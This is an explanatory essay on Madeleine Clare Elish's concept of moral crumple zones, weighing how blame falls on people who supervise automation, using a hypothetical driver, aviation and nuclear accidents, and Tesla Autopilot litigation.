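# Moral crumple zones and the blame placed on people who supervise automation

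## What supervising automation means, and what it means to be responsible

Supervising automation means watching a machine do a task and stepping in when it goes wrong. Drivers supervise cars that steer themselves, pilots supervise cockpit automation, and office workers now supervise AI software that acts on their files and accounts. When the machine fails and somebody gets hurt, the supervisor is often the person closest to the harm. *Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2016) argues that supervisors can take the blame for failures they had little power to prevent, and names their position after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash.

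Suppose Ruth is driving home on the highway with her car's driver assistance on. For forty minutes the car has steered and kept its distance from the traffic without trouble. Then it comes to a work zone, where a contractor has painted new lane lines and left the old ones showing. The car follows the old lines towards a parked truck. No alarm sounds. Ruth has looked down to change the radio station, and when she looks up she has about one second to react. A car at 60 miles an hour covers 88 feet in that time. She brakes too late and hits the truck, which lurches forward and breaks a road worker's leg.

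### Level 2 and Level 3

Ruth's car has partial automation, or Level 2 on the scale that SAE International, an engineering standards body, introduced in 2014. The scale runs from 0, no automation, to 5, a car that drives itself anywhere. A Level 2 system both steers and controls speed, typically by centring the car in its lane while adaptive cruise control holds its distance from the vehicle ahead. According to the SAE chart in PAVE's *Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), a handout from an education campaign, you are driving whenever such a feature is on, even if your feet are off the pedals and the car is steering. The driver's job is to supervise the feature constantly, and to steer, brake or accelerate whenever safety requires.

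At Level 3 the system does all of the driving while it is on, though only under limited conditions, such as a traffic jam. The person in the driver's seat is not driving then, but must take over when the system signals. SAE International's *Automated Driving* (2014) put the scale's key distinction between Levels 2 and 3, where the human stops performing part of the driving task and the system performs all of it. The current edition, SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), keeps the boundary in the same place. The difference is large for a supervisor, because a Level 3 driver can wait for a request to take over, while a Level 2 driver cannot count on a warning and has to notice the failure herself, as Ruth had to notice the truck.

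The level records who has which job, and it is a poor guide to how much the car can do. *Mercedes Is Bringing Hands-Free Driving To Certain U.S. Highways In 2027* (DeMattia) described a system that takes a car through city streets from its starting point to its destination but is still Level 2, so the driver must pay attention, keep her hands on the wheel and take over when necessary. Tesla's Full Self-Driving (Supervised) is also Level 2, although some owners use it for 95% of their trips, according to TechSpot's *Some Tesla owners are using Full Self-Driving for 95% of their trips* (2026). Tesla has promised unsupervised driving in customers' cars for 2027, as reported in *Tesla skipped the most important shareholder question on its earnings call* (Lambert, 2026). For now, everyone who uses the system must watch the road. *Elon Musk says Tesla self-driving makes seniors safer* (Osmonbekov,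 2026) pointed out that Tesla's own fine print requires this of the 93-year-old in one of its advertisements, and that the older drivers who most need the system may be the least able to supervise it.

A driver would be busy if her car made a mistake every few minutes, but she has almost nothing to do if it makes one every few months. Whether someone who only watches can still intervene in time is an empirical question.

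An AI agent is an AI system that carries out multi-step tasks by acting on software, files or accounts. Its supervisor gives it a goal, watches as much of the work as she chooses, and answers approval prompts, which are requests to allow or refuse the agent's next action.

### What "responsible" can mean

In NHTSA's *Levels of Automation*, a one-page guide from the US road-safety regulator, the Level 2 driver is "fully responsible for driving the vehicle". This describes the driver's job, though after a crash it sounds like a finding of blame. Philosophers call this kind of duty role-responsibility. Tognazzini (2013), in *Responsibility*, gives the example of his duty as a new father to help care for his child, which he has whether or not anything has gone wrong. In 2014, SAE International was careful to describe its levels as "descriptive rather than normative and technical rather than legal".

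Once harm has happened, "responsible" can mean at least four other things: that someone caused the harm, deserves blame for it, owes compensation for it, or is guilty of a crime. The legal philosopher H.L.A. Hart distinguished the senses of the word with a story about a drunken sea captain, which Karin Boxer discusses in her chapter of Pulman's *Hart on Responsibility*. The captain was responsible for his passengers' safety, since that was his job. He got drunk every night of the voyage and was responsible for the loss of the ship, meaning that he caused it, though he maintained that the winter storms were responsible. A criminal court found him responsible for his negligent conduct, a civil court held him responsible for the lives and property lost, and he is morally responsible for the deaths. All these senses apply to the captain because of his drinking, but they may not all apply to Ruth.

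Having caused the harm is the easiest of the four to establish. *Unravelling Responsibility for AI* (Porter, Ryan and colleagues, 2023) suggests a test from legal theory, under which a cause is a necessary element of a set of conditions that together suffice for the outcome. The old lane line, software that follows it, a parked truck and a driver looking at her radio make up such a set. In the story, if any one of them had been missing, the others would not have produced the crash. Ruth, the maker's software and the contractor's leftover paint are therefore all causes, and the test does not rank them.

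Deserving blame takes more than that. Philosophers often require control and knowledge, and Duff's *Legal and Moral Responsibility* (2009) illustrates both with a valuable vase. One visitor knocks it over because a running child has slammed into him. Another opens a door, not knowing that someone has just put the vase behind it. Both helped to break the vase, but neither is to blame. Porter and colleagues ask whether a person could practically have done otherwise and could reasonably have foreseen the consequences, questions that fit a supervisor well. They add that she must also have fallen short of a moral duty or an expected standard of care before anyone holds her to account. Ruth could have kept her eyes up and knew that she should, so some blame seems fair. If she had been watching and the car had swerved half a second before impact, she would have lacked control, like the visitor whom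 the child hit.

People can also be blamed for what they did or failed to do earlier. Duff imagines a driver whose steering suddenly fails. The driver cannot avoid the collision at that moment, but we may still blame him if he never had the car checked. The same reasoning applies to Ruth's decision to look down, and to the car's maker. If the maker's engineers had a file of complaints about cars following old lines in work zones and left the software alone, they would deserve blame, possibly a good deal of it, but Ruth would be no less careless.

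Criminal guilt is usually narrower. A prosecutor must normally prove both a guilty act and a guilty state of mind, such as intention, knowledge or recklessness, and negligence is often not enough. Duff gives two reasons for this restriction. Punishment is a heavy burden, so people should have a fair opportunity to avoid it, and a conviction condemns a person, so only those who deserve condemnation should be convicted. Some offences, however, require no guilty mind, and others cover negligence. Depending on the jurisdiction, Ruth might or might not face a traffic charge for glancing at the radio. She would be much more likely to be prosecuted for falling asleep.

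Compensation is a matter for civil law, where the answer can differ again. The road worker may have a good claim against Ruth, the maker, or both, whether or not a prosecutor brings charges. Under strict product liability, a maker can owe money for a defective product even if no one proves the maker was careless. The software itself owes nothing and deserves no blame. Porter and colleagues treat an AI system as something that can cause harm but is neither a legal person nor a moral agent, so the inquiry has to turn to people and institutions.

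### The law of who pays

Four legal terms cover most of the claims that follow a crash like Ruth's.

Negligence is a failure to take the care that a reasonable person would take in the same position. In common-law countries the injured person must show that the defendant owed a duty of care and breached it, that the breach caused the harm, and that the harm was of a kind the duty covered.

A design defect is a legal finding that a product's design made it unreasonably dangerous. In a lawsuit over a fatal 2019 crash involving Tesla's Autopilot, the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida set out Florida's two tests in its *Omnibus Order on Motion for Summary Judgment and Daubert Motions* (2025). Under the first, a design is defective if the product was less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect when used as intended or in a way the maker could reasonably foresee. Under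 the second, it is defective if a reasonable alternative design would have reduced the foreseeable risk and leaving it out made the product not reasonably safe, so neither test requires a product that can never hurt anyone.

Failure to warn is a claim that the maker did not tell users enough about a product's dangers. The claimant must show that the warning was inadequate and that this caused the injury. A maker has no duty to warn of a danger that is obvious or that the user already knows about.

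Comparative fault divides responsibility for a harm among several parties by percentage. Florida's version, in the Florida Senate's *Comparative fault* (2026), covers product claims as well as ordinary negligence. If the road worker's losses come to $1,000,000 and a jury puts 60% of the fault on Ruth and 40% on the maker, Ruth owes $600,000 and the maker owes $400,000. If Ruth cannot pay, the statute does not let the worker collect her share from the maker. If he sues only the maker, the maker can still ask the jury to assign part of the fault to Ruth, provided that it names her in its pleadings and proves her fault at trial.

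A jury that has to divide 100% of the fault cannot raise one share without lowering another, so every defendant has a reason to point to the others' fault. Each percentage point that moves from the maker to Ruth saves the maker $10,000. Moral blame doesn't have to add up to a fixed total, since discovering that the engineers were careless does not make Ruth any less careless. The stakes are even higher for a driver who is hurt and sues. If Ruth had broken her own leg and had the same losses, she would have recovered $600,000 at 40% fault but nothing at 60%, because in Florida a claimant who bears more than half the fault for her own injury generally recovers no damages.

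### Three kinds of control

"She was in control of the car" is as ambiguous as "she was responsible for the crash". One kind of control is doing the task. The software had this kind of control just before the crash, when it was steering and managing the speed, even though the SAE chart counts Ruth as the driver.

Another kind of control is being able to stop the system. Ruth could have overridden it with the brake pedal or the steering wheel. The supervisor's job depends on this kind of control, which comes in degrees, because a brake is useful only to someone who knows she needs it and has time to press it. Porter and colleagues argue that a role should require only what a person can practically achieve with the support available, and they cite instantaneous takeover of an autonomous vehicle as an unrealistic demand. Ruth failed at her job if it was achievable, but if it wasn't, she had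 little practical ability to stop the car.

The third kind belongs to whoever designed the system. The maker chose the roads where the assistance would switch on, how closely the car would check that Ruth was watching, and what would set off an alarm. An employer that uses a system makes some of these choices too, such as how long a shift of watching lasts. Nobody at the maker could have saved the road worker that evening, but the engineers could change how often cars like Ruth's steer at parked trucks.

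The Florida crash had all three. The driver, George McGee, had Autopilot on but was doing part of the driving himself. He was pressing the accelerator and going 62 miles an hour on a road where the system would have held the car to 45. He dropped his phone and reached for it. Both sides agreed that in the last five seconds he was better placed than Tesla to avoid the crash. Tesla had let Autopilot run on two-lane county roads, although it instructed drivers in the owner's manual to use the steering feature only on highways and limited-access roads. The U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida rejected Tesla's argument that McGee was the sole cause and sent the design claim to a jury. McGee had conceded that driving safely was his job and that he had failed to do it, but the court reasoned that this did not necessarily make him solely responsible for the collision.

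Does blame follow control, and should it? The first question is about whom juries, prosecutors, companies and the public blame when supervised automation fails, and whether the people they blame had much power over the outcome. The second is about fairness, and the answer depends heavily on which kind of control one means. Someone who thinks the power to stop the car matters most will look first at Ruth and want to know whether she really had that power, while someone who thinks design matters more will start with the maker and have to say how much of Ruth's carelessness it should have foreseen.

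## The view that supervisors are blamed for failures they could not control

Madeleine Clare Elish, an anthropologist, argues that the people blamed for a failure are often not the ones who had control over it. She posted a version of *Moral Crumple Zones* in 2016 and published the final article in 2019. The article starts from the observation that automation spreads control over a task among many people. An airline pilot, for example, shares control of a flight with the engineers who wrote the autopilot's software, the managers who decided how to train the crew and the regulators who approved the aircraft, some of whom did their work years before takeoff.

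Rules and habit still leave responsibility with whoever is at the controls, so that person is the obvious one to blame after an accident. Blaming the operator also helps the technology's reputation, because people who put a crash down to pilot error can go on believing that the aircraft is sound. A moral crumple zone protects what Elish calls "the integrity of the technological system" at the operator's expense, whereas a car's crumple zone protects the driver.

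Elish claims both that people blame supervisors and that they are wrong to do so, since she defines a moral crumple zone as a case where responsibility is misattributed to someone who had limited control. Evidence for the first claim is easier to find.

### Autopilots in court

The idea grew out of a history of aviation that Elish wrote with Tim Hwang, *Praise the Machine! Punish the Human!* (2015). American law had already absorbed the autopilot without much trouble, so Elish and Hwang doubted some legal scholars' prediction that driverless cars would cause a crisis because nobody would be driving when they crashed. In 1916 a New York Times headline announced a device that made airships "foolproof". In 1947 a US military plane crossed the Atlantic under the control of a program on punched cards while, according to Time magazine, most of the crew played cards or read books. Elish and Hwang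 found that, on the whole, the designers of such machines did not take on more of the liability when flights went wrong.

The lawsuits have had mixed results. When a faulty autopilot threw an American Airlines plane into a sudden manoeuvre and injured a passenger, a jury sided with the airline, but a California appeal court reversed the verdict, holding that the airline had to prove the cause was unknown and unpreventable. In *Klein v. United States*, a small plane crashed in the wake of a jet, and the court attributed the crash to the pilot's decision not to use his autopilot, which would have corrected for the turbulence. A suit against the autopilot maker Bendix over an unguarded switch failed because the equipment manual warned that someone could operate the switch by accident. But in *Federal Insurance Co. v. Piper Aircraft Corp.*, a federal appeal court upheld a verdict against an aircraft's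 manufacturer, on evidence that the autopilot had malfunctioned when it should have disengaged. Aviation lawyers told Elish and Hwang that plaintiffs now very rarely win against autopilot makers. Crashes tend to destroy the evidence such a case needs.

These cases only partly support the paper's title. The pilot in *Klein* had plenty of control because he was flying by hand, and the court blamed him for using too little automation. A passenger who sues usually sues the airline, which pays for its pilots' mistakes. Elish and Hwang call the human operator a "liability sponge", which describes the harm to a pilot's reputation better than the harm to his finances. The term may fit a private driver even better, since she has no airline to pay for her mistakes.

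### The part that can officially fail

A US federal regulation makes the pilot in command "directly responsible for" the operation of the aircraft and "the final authority" on it. Courts have used this rule to decide who is liable, although it appears to describe a job, as the SAE levels do, and there are good reasons to give one person on board the last word. As Elish and Hwang read it, the pilot is responsible for the flight whether he uses the autopilot, leaves it off or uses it wrongly, and even if he makes a mistake because it gave him false information, unless someone can prove that the manufacturer was negligent or the equipment defective.

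Autopilots must be designed so that pilots can quickly disengage or overpower them. Guidance issued in 2011 by the Federal Aviation Administration, the US regulator, also allows for reaction time. After recognising a malfunction, a pilot must have three seconds to begin correcting it in climb, cruise or descent, and one second in manoeuvres or on approach. Elish and Hwang knew of no study that supported either figure.

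Suppose an autopilot disconnects, sounds its warning and gives the pilot three seconds to respond. The pilot, who has spent two hours watching screens, does the wrong thing, and the aircraft crashes. The autopilot has met its standard. The combination of pilot and autopilot failed, but no certificate covers that combination. Elish concludes that the pilot is the only component left that can have malfunctioned. The guidance she cites is for small aircraft, and airliners have separate rules, so it is better evidence of how regulators think than of what they required of any particular airliner.

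### Three Mile Island

At about 4 a.m. on 28 March 1979, two maintenance workers at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania were trying to clear a clogged pipe when they accidentally cut off the water that carries heat away from the reactor's cooling loop. In Elish's account, the automatic systems coped at first by shutting down the reactor and starting backup pumps. But someone had left valves closed after a routine test two days earlier, so the backup water could not get through. A relief valve then opened to let off pressure, as designed, but it jammed open and the reactor's cooling water began to drain away.

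The operators had alarms going off and, according to Elish, no direct reading of the cooling-water level. They had to infer it from another tank, which stayed full throughout. They decided there was too much water in the system and shut off the remaining emergency pumps. The reactor went without adequate cooling for more than sixteen hours, and over a third of the uranium core melted.

Within two weeks of the Three Mile Island accident, the Los Angeles Times ran a front-page headline reading "Nuclear Accident Blamed Primarily on Human Error". An Associated Press story about the regulator's report opened with the claim that operators had turned a minor accident into a major one, and mentioned only at the end that control rooms were often badly designed. A presidential commission found systemic problems at the plant, but also wrote that the accident would have been a minor incident "except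 for human failures". Twenty years later, a journalist said in a television documentary that the plant would have recovered on its own if the operators had left the pumps alone.

He may well have been right. But the operators shut off the pumps because of misleading instruments that other people had chosen. The plant's managers had known about the clogging for weeks and had kept the reactor running. Elish writes that they had also told workers to cut corners when testing the valves, to save time and money. The operators could have kept the core cool but did not know they needed to, so they resemble Duff's visitor who did not know about the vase behind the door.

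### Air France 447

Air France Flight 447 left Rio de Janeiro for Paris on 31 May 2009 with 228 people on board. A few hours later, while the captain rested and two co-pilots were in charge of the Airbus A330, ice crystals probably blocked the probes that measure airspeed. *Final Report On the accident on 1st June 2009* (2012), by the French air accident investigation agency BEA, describes what followed almost second by second.

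At 2:10:05 the autopilot disconnected. The flight controls then changed from "normal law", in which the computers prevent the pilot from stalling the aircraft, to "alternate law", in which they do not. An aircraft stalls when its wings meet the air at too steep an angle to hold it up, and the pilot recovers by lowering the nose. The co-pilot who was flying raised it. His colleague called out that they had lost the speed readings, saw that the aircraft was climbing and asked him several times to descend. He lowered the nose somewhat, but the climb continued. At 2:10:51 the stall warning started, and it sounded continuously for 54 seconds while he applied full thrust and kept pulling the nose up.

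By the time the captain returned, about a minute and a half after the autopilot disconnected, the aircraft was at roughly 35,000 feet and falling at 10,000 feet a minute. The aircraft was so deep in the stall that its measured airspeed then fell below 60 knots, and the stall warning stopped because Airbus had designed the system to reject readings of the wing's angle below that speed. When the co-pilot pushed the nose down, the readings became valid and the warning started again. At least twice he responded by pulling up, which silenced it. The aircraft hit the sea at 2:14:28, and everyone on board died.

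Elish emphasizes that the stall warning sounded when the pilot did the right thing, which was extremely misleading. But the co-pilot had already stalled the aircraft in the previous minute, while the warning was sounding as it should, and the BEA thought it was doubtless too late to recover by the time the captain returned.

The pilots' actions in the first minute are easier to defend. The computers had detected that the airspeeds disagreed, but the cockpit displayed no message about it. The stall warning sounded briefly, twice, just after the autopilot disconnected, which may have made it seem unreliable. Guidance bars on the co-pilot's display kept vanishing and reappearing, and may have indicated that he should raise the nose. Neither co-pilot had trained in flying by hand at high altitude. The probes that froze had met requirements stricter than the certification standard, which supports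 Elish's complaint about how little a certificate can show.

American news coverage of the report concentrated on the pilots. CNN's story, which Elish quotes, led with a crew who did not know how to react. It didn't mention until the second half that Airbus already knew about icing in the probes and had begun replacing them. The first aircraft had received its new probes two days before the crash.

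The French courts took much longer and reached a different conclusion. Investigating judges dismissed the case against Airbus and Air France in 2019, but an appeal ruling sent the companies to trial. A court acquitted them in 2023. It found errors of "imprudence" but, as quoted in Claims Journal's *Airbus, Air France Found Guilty in 2009 Rio-Paris Crash* (2026), "no indisputable link of causality". On 21 May 2026 the Paris appeal court (Cour d'appel de Paris, 2026) convicted both companies of involuntary manslaughter and fined each the maximum of €225,000.

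*Les fautes retenues* (2026), the Cour d'appel de Paris' summary of the faults, covers much of what had gone wrong for the pilots in that first minute. Airbus had not given crews a message explaining the failure, had underrated its danger and had been slow to tell airlines about it. Air France had not trained its pilots for it and had made poor use of reports from crews who met the same problem in 2008 and 2009. The court rejected the defence that the pilots' errors alone had caused the crash. It held the companies "solely and entirely responsible", according to AFP's *Air France, Airbus convicted of manslaughter in 2009 Paris-Rio crash* (2026). "Solely" presumably refers to fault, because the summary describes the companies' negligence as an indirect cause of the deaths, so the pilots' actions could still be a direct cause.

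The verdict is not final. Both companies said they would appeal, according to DW's *French court finds Airbus, Air France guilty in 2009 crash* (2026). Airbus pointed out in its statement, *AF447 Flight* (2026), that the prosecutors and the judges of 2019 and 2023 had taken the opposite view.

### Therac-25 and the conditions for the pattern

Elish also discusses a case in which the operators escaped blame. The Therac-25, a computerised radiation-therapy machine, gave massive overdoses in six known accidents in the mid-1980s. If a technician quickly typed a certain incorrect series of commands, the machine delivered radiation while the screen showed an error and no dose. The technician would then try again. The software was at fault. A 1986 New York Times headline used the phrase "Computer Mistake", and the lawsuits were against the manufacturer.

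| Case | What the operators knew | What they could do | Who took the blame |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three Mile Island | Something was wrong, but their instruments suggested too much water | Run or stop the emergency pumps | The operators, in early headlines and partly in the presidential commission's report |
| Air France 447 | The airspeed readings had gone and a stall warning was sounding | Lower the nose | The pilots, in news coverage in 2012; Airbus and Air France, in court in 2026 |
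| Therac-25 | The screen showed an error and no dose, though some patients felt pain | Stop treatment, if they had a reason to | The manufacturer, in the press and in lawsuits |

Elish uses these contrasts to work out when to expect a moral crumple zone, and timing is one factor. Reporters were writing about Three Mile Island within days, before anyone had a full explanation, whereas the Therac-25 accidents became public nearly two years after the first overdose, when investigators had already traced the fault to the manufacturer. *Unsafe at any AUC* (Kroll, Smart and colleagues, 2026), a study of what AI developers could learn from past disasters, attributes the delay to overconfidence in the machine's design and poor risk assessment, which led people to discount the early incidents.

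Another condition is that the machine worked as its designers intended, which the Therac-25 did not. The A330's autopilot disconnected as designed when it lost its airspeed data, so a reporter looking for something that had malfunctioned would soon focus on the crew.

The Therac-25 technicians had almost no way of knowing about the overdoses, and the press did not blame them. So blame does seem to depend on control to some extent, at least when the lack of control is obvious. The people most at risk of blame are those who had some information and some power to act, because afterwards anyone can see what they should have done. A driver like Ruth is in this position because she can see the road and brake. Elish answers "Probably" to the question of whether self-driving cars will create moral crumple zones, and she gives the safety driver in Uber's fatal 2018 crash in Tempe, Arizona, as an early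 example.

With only three cases, which differ in several ways at once, there is no telling which of these conditions does most of the work.

### Scapegoats and gaps

A scapegoat is usually somebody's choice. If the maker of Ruth's car knew that its software was at fault and told reporters that she was a careless driver, it would be making her a scapegoat. A moral crumple zone can arise without anyone planning it. The engineers could be honest, and the police officer and the newspaper could accurately report that Ruth was looking at the radio. She would still take most of the blame, because her job was to catch whatever the software missed and nobody had looked into whether she could. Replacing Ruth would not help, since the next driver would have the same job. Elish allows that operators may end up in this position by accident or by intention, and says that the way the system is built puts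 them there.

Elish connects this to four barriers to accountability that the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum described in 1996. The first, which Nissenbaum called the problem of many hands, is that so many people work on a computer system that no one person seems answerable for it. The others are that people treat bugs as a fact of life, that they blame the computer, and that companies own software without accepting liability for what it does. Nissenbaum was explaining why it can be hard to hold anyone to account, a problem that later writers developed under the name "responsibility gap". Elish is interested in what happens next, when the nearest operator is held responsible.

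### How well the argument holds up

The operators did make mistakes. Those at Three Mile Island turned off pumps that the core needed, and Elish says their actions "without a doubt" contributed to the accident. In another case, a trained pilot pulled the plane's nose up through nearly a minute of stall warnings. The best reply to blaming them for these mistakes is that a mistake counts heavily against someone only if other competent people in the same position would have avoided it. Kroll and colleagues recommend starting from the assumption that operators were acting in good faith, on the information they had at the time.

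The case of Flight 447 offers some evidence for this view. BEA looked at earlier incidents in which A330s and A340s had lost their airspeed readings. It found that other crews also tended to dismiss the stall warning as false, and expected that future crews might do the same. This only partly helps the pilots' case, because the earlier incidents had apparently not led to any large departure from the flight path. So the steep climb looks more like the co-pilot's own error, even if poor training and misleading displays made it more likely.

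A sceptic could also complain about how Elish selected her cases. She chose Three Mile Island and Flight 447, which are among the most studied accidents of the past fifty years, because they fit her concept. Two good examples can show that moral crumple zones exist, but not how common they are. Elish would probably agree, since she aimed to introduce a concept and says outright that moral crumple zones are not a property of every automated system.

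The history of autopilot lawsuits offers broader evidence, but the outcomes were mixed. Elish and Hwang also cite a federal finding that crew error caused most US airline accidents between 1978 and 1990. That finding doesn't show whether crews were blamed for failures they could not control either, because investigators can name a crew as the cause regardless of how much control it had over the aircraft. Accident files also leave out the flights on which a pilot caught the automation's mistake.

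Elish says that she studies cultural perceptions of blame, mainly in the United States, and not legal liability. The two can differ, as they did over Flight 447. She argues that perceptions still matter because they influence the law through news stories and official accident reports, and because people who think an accident was their own fault may never use their rights. If Ruth had broken her leg and felt ashamed of having looked at the radio, she might never have asked a lawyer about the car's software. This is plausible, but Elish gives little direct evidence for it, and the French judges of 2026 were evidently able to set aside the headlines of 2012. However, that took a trial, an appeal and a judgment of more than 400 pages, and few car crashes will receive that much scrutiny.

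The most serious gap in the concept is that it includes no standard for how much blame would be fair. We cannot say that people misattributed responsibility to a pilot without some idea of the correct attribution, which Elish does not supply. A person's share of the control is not enough to settle this, because someone with very little control may still deserve a lot of blame for using it recklessly. Read loosely, "moral crumple zone" would cover any operator who had limited control and was blamed, including one who had fallen asleep.

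Elish calls the concept "a provocation to rethink" how people assign responsibility, so it can be useful without providing a formula for doing so. It can still direct an investigator to check whether the operator's job was reasonable. In an MIT Technology Review article, Elish urges regulators to look at whole systems of people and machines, including whether the design sets the operator up to fail. The co-pilots of Flight 447 had to fly by hand at high altitude, without training for it and without a message telling them what had broken, which was fairly clearly too much to ask. Ruth's case is harder because it depends on whether an ordinary driver can watch a car steer itself for forty minutes and still react within a second, and perhaps also on what she agreed to when she switched the system on.

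## The view that the driver took on the task and deserves the blame

Ruth chose to switch on her car's driver assistance because it made the trip easier, and she could have steered the car home herself. She knew she had to watch the road, and the brake pedal worked the whole way. The road worker hadn't agreed to any of this and got nothing out of it. On this view, Ruth took on a task, did it badly and hurt somebody, so most of the blame is hers.

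The view is more convincing for drivers than for the people in Elish's cases. The operators at Three Mile Island could not choose their instruments, and the co-pilots of Flight 447 had only the training Air France gave them. A private driver chooses the car, the road and when to turn the system on. If supervising it is tedious and hard to do well, she can turn it off at any time and steer, which she knows how to do. The difficulty of supervising is therefore a weaker excuse for Ruth than for someone whose employer requires it.

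Suppose that Ruth's neighbour, in an ordinary car, looks down at his radio in the same work zone, drifts along the old lane lines and hits the same truck. Almost everyone would blame him. It would be strange if Ruth deserved less blame merely because she had paid for a feature that helps with the driving. Anyone who wants to excuse her has to explain why having the feature makes her less responsible.

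### Blame for an earlier choice

Ruth had about one second to react, which may have been too little for anyone. But she may still be to blame for an earlier choice, like Duff's driver who never had his car checked. Philosophers call this reasoning tracing, because it traces responsibility back from a time when a person lacked control to an earlier time when she had it. Ruth was in full control when she decided to look at the radio, and she knew that a car can get into trouble while nobody is watching the road.

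Tracing justifies only as much blame as the earlier choice deserved, though. A man who drives home drunk, and so cannot brake in time for a child, took a large risk that he could easily have foreseen. Nearly every driver glances at the radio for a second or two. If that is all Ruth did, she was slightly careless and very unlucky. If she had been watching a film for ten minutes, she would deserve far more blame for the same crash, even though she would still have had only one second to react.

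A driver may also never have chosen to stop paying attention. She can keep her eyes on the road for forty minutes and gradually stop taking in what she sees. The only earlier choice to trace the blame back to is then switching the system on, which is legal and is what the maker sells it for. The argument is stronger against drivers who picked up a phone than against those who tried to watch and failed.

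### The argument from business groups

Business groups made a legal version of this argument in two briefs they filed on 9 July 2026 in *Benavides v. Tesla*, the Florida lawsuit over the crash in which George McGee reached for his dropped phone. The jury had put 67% of the fault on McGee and 33% on Tesla (Marquette Law School, 2025), and Tesla has appealed.

The *Brief of the Chamber of Commerce of the United States of America* (2026), by the Chamber and three other trade associations, starts from a 1979 Florida Supreme Court ruling that a manufacturer does not insure people against every injury its product causes. The plaintiffs had argued that McGee's car should have limited Autopilot to suitable roads, used a camera to check that he was watching, and braked automatically for hazards outside its lane. The Chamber replies that none of these features was standard in 2019, and that Florida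 law judges a product by what engineers knew when it was built. Some of the features could also have caused harm. A car that brakes for more hazards will sometimes brake for one that isn't there, and the car behind may hit it.

The Chamber also argues that Tesla had no duty to warn anyone about what McGee did, because the danger was obvious. Florida courts have found no duty to warn people that a car running in gear may roll if they release the parking brake, or that they may fall off equipment nine feet high. Speeding through a stop sign while feeling around for a phone is at least as obviously dangerous. The Chamber points out that nobody would have expected a warning about that if the car had lacked Autopilot. This is the same comparison as the one between Ruth and her neighbour, and it is hard to answer in McGee's case.

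Everybody knows that looking away from the road is dangerous, but fewer people would know exactly which kinds of help they lose by pressing the accelerator. McGee had his foot on it, which overrides the part of Autopilot that controls speed. According to Condon and Krisher (2025), in *Tesla's Autopilot trial will rule whether EV that killed a stargazing student*, the plaintiffs alleged that he was relying on Autopilot to slow or stop the car for obstacles. The Chamber answers that Tesla's warnings covered this situation.

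The Chamber overstates how much McGee had switched off when it writes that he "overrode every safety feature" of the car. Alex Lemann, a law professor who followed the case, writes in Marquette Law School's *Updates on the Latest High-Profile Tesla Crash* (2026) that, according to the evidence at trial, pressing the accelerator overrode the cruise control but left the automatic steering, emergency braking and collision warning on. McGee was still at fault for looking down, but he had not taken over all of the driving.

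The other brief, by the Washington Legal Foundation (2026), is only about punitive damages, which a court awards to punish a defendant rather than to compensate a victim. The jury awarded $200 million in punitive damages, on top of about $43 million in compensation from Tesla. The Foundation argues that Florida reserves punitive damages for conduct close to manslaughter, and that Tesla's was nothing like that. It notes that Tesla had followed industry standards and kept improving its warnings and safety features, and that the jury had found someone else mainly responsible. These are decent reasons against punishing Tesla so heavily, but weaker reasons for thinking that it did nothing wrong, since a company can follow industry standards and still be careless if the standards are low.

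Both briefs warn that heavy liability will keep safer products off the market. Suppose a driver-assistance system prevents 100 crashes a year and contributes to five, because some drivers rely on it too much. If the maker has to pay for the five and gets no credit in court for the 100, it may decide not to sell the system, and more people will get hurt. The Chamber says Tesla might have limited its liability by leaving driver assistance out of the car, and calls the verdict an "innovation tax".

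This could happen, but the maker does benefit from preventing the 100 crashes, since people pay for safer cars. Liability for the other five also gives it a reason to reduce them to two. The briefs offer little evidence on which effect is larger. The Foundation cites an article from 1989 and a paper from 2012 to show that large awards discourage new products, but both are older than Autopilot. Even if the business groups are right about incentives, that would be a reason to limit what makers pay, but it would not make drivers more blameworthy.

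### How Tesla has explained crashes

Tesla's strategy in Autopilot lawsuits has been to blame the driver, according to Marquette Law School's *Tesla to Face Jury Trial over Autopilot Defects*, published as the Florida trial began in 2025. The facts have often supported this defense. In 2018, Walter Huang died in Mountain View, California, when his car hit a concrete barrier while he was playing a game on his phone. Tesla settled that lawsuit on the eve of trial, so no jury decided how to divide the fault.

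Marquette Law School noted that every fatal Autopilot crash up to then had involved a distracted driver. That pattern would be likely whoever was to blame, so it supports Tesla less than it seems to. The system depends on a driver to catch its mistakes, so the mistakes that kill people will mostly be ones that a driver did not catch.

Tesla said in a statement, quoted by Condon and Krisher, that the Florida crash "was caused by a distracted driver" and "had nothing to do with Tesla's Autopilot technology". McGee was certainly distracted, but that does not rule out a role for Autopilot, because a crash can have several causes. The plaintiffs said that data and video showed Autopilot detecting the parked vehicle and failing to warn McGee. The jury evidently thought that Tesla had contributed to the crash.

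Earlier juries had sided with Tesla. The company won the first trial over Autopilot in April 2023, as described in Marquette Law School's *Tesla Wins First Trial Involving “Autopilot,” but More Serious Cases Loom* (2023). It also won the first trial over a fatal crash linked to the system. The driver had been drinking, and the jury concluded that Tesla was not to blame.

These verdicts settle less about drivers than they may appear to, because jurors in a lawsuit against a carmaker decide whether the claimants have proved their case against the company. They can reject that case without deciding how much blame the driver deserves. The Florida trial was also the first in which the victim was a bystander. A bystander can complain about both the driver and the car, while a driver who has been drinking is in a poor position to complain about his car. This complicates the argument that Ruth endangered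 someone who had agreed to nothing. The road worker's lack of consent makes her carelessness worse, but it does not help the maker, because the worker had not agreed to the car's design either.

### The crash in Katy

At about 8 p.m. on 19 June 2026, a Tesla Model 3 reached the end of a residential street in Katy, Texas, where drivers have to turn. It went straight on and crashed through the front of a house, killing Martha Avila, 76, who was standing in the front room. The driver, Michael Butler, told paramedics that the car was on Autopilot. According to the arrest affidavit, as described in Reuters' *Tesla driver charged with manslaughter over crash into Texas home* (2026), he said he was on a DoorDash delivery run, changed the music on the touch screen and eventually "passed out".

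Tesla disputed this within days. Its chief executive, Elon Musk, wrote on X that Butler's account made no sense because Full Self-Driving goes slowly through neighbourhoods. Ashok Elluswamy, who runs the company's AI software, added that Butler had overridden the system by pressing the accelerator all the way down. ABC News' *Texas man charged with manslaughter in Tesla crash that killed a woman* (2026) quoted Elluswamy as saying that the car was going 73 miles an hour and that the pedal was still down after the crash.

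On 15 July, the National Transportation Safety Board, the federal agency that investigates major transport accidents, confirmed that Butler had engaged Full Self-Driving (Supervised) and then overridden it by pressing the accelerator all the way down (*Passenger Vehicle Collision with Residence*, preliminary report, 2026). The car was going over 70 in a 30-mile-an-hour zone.

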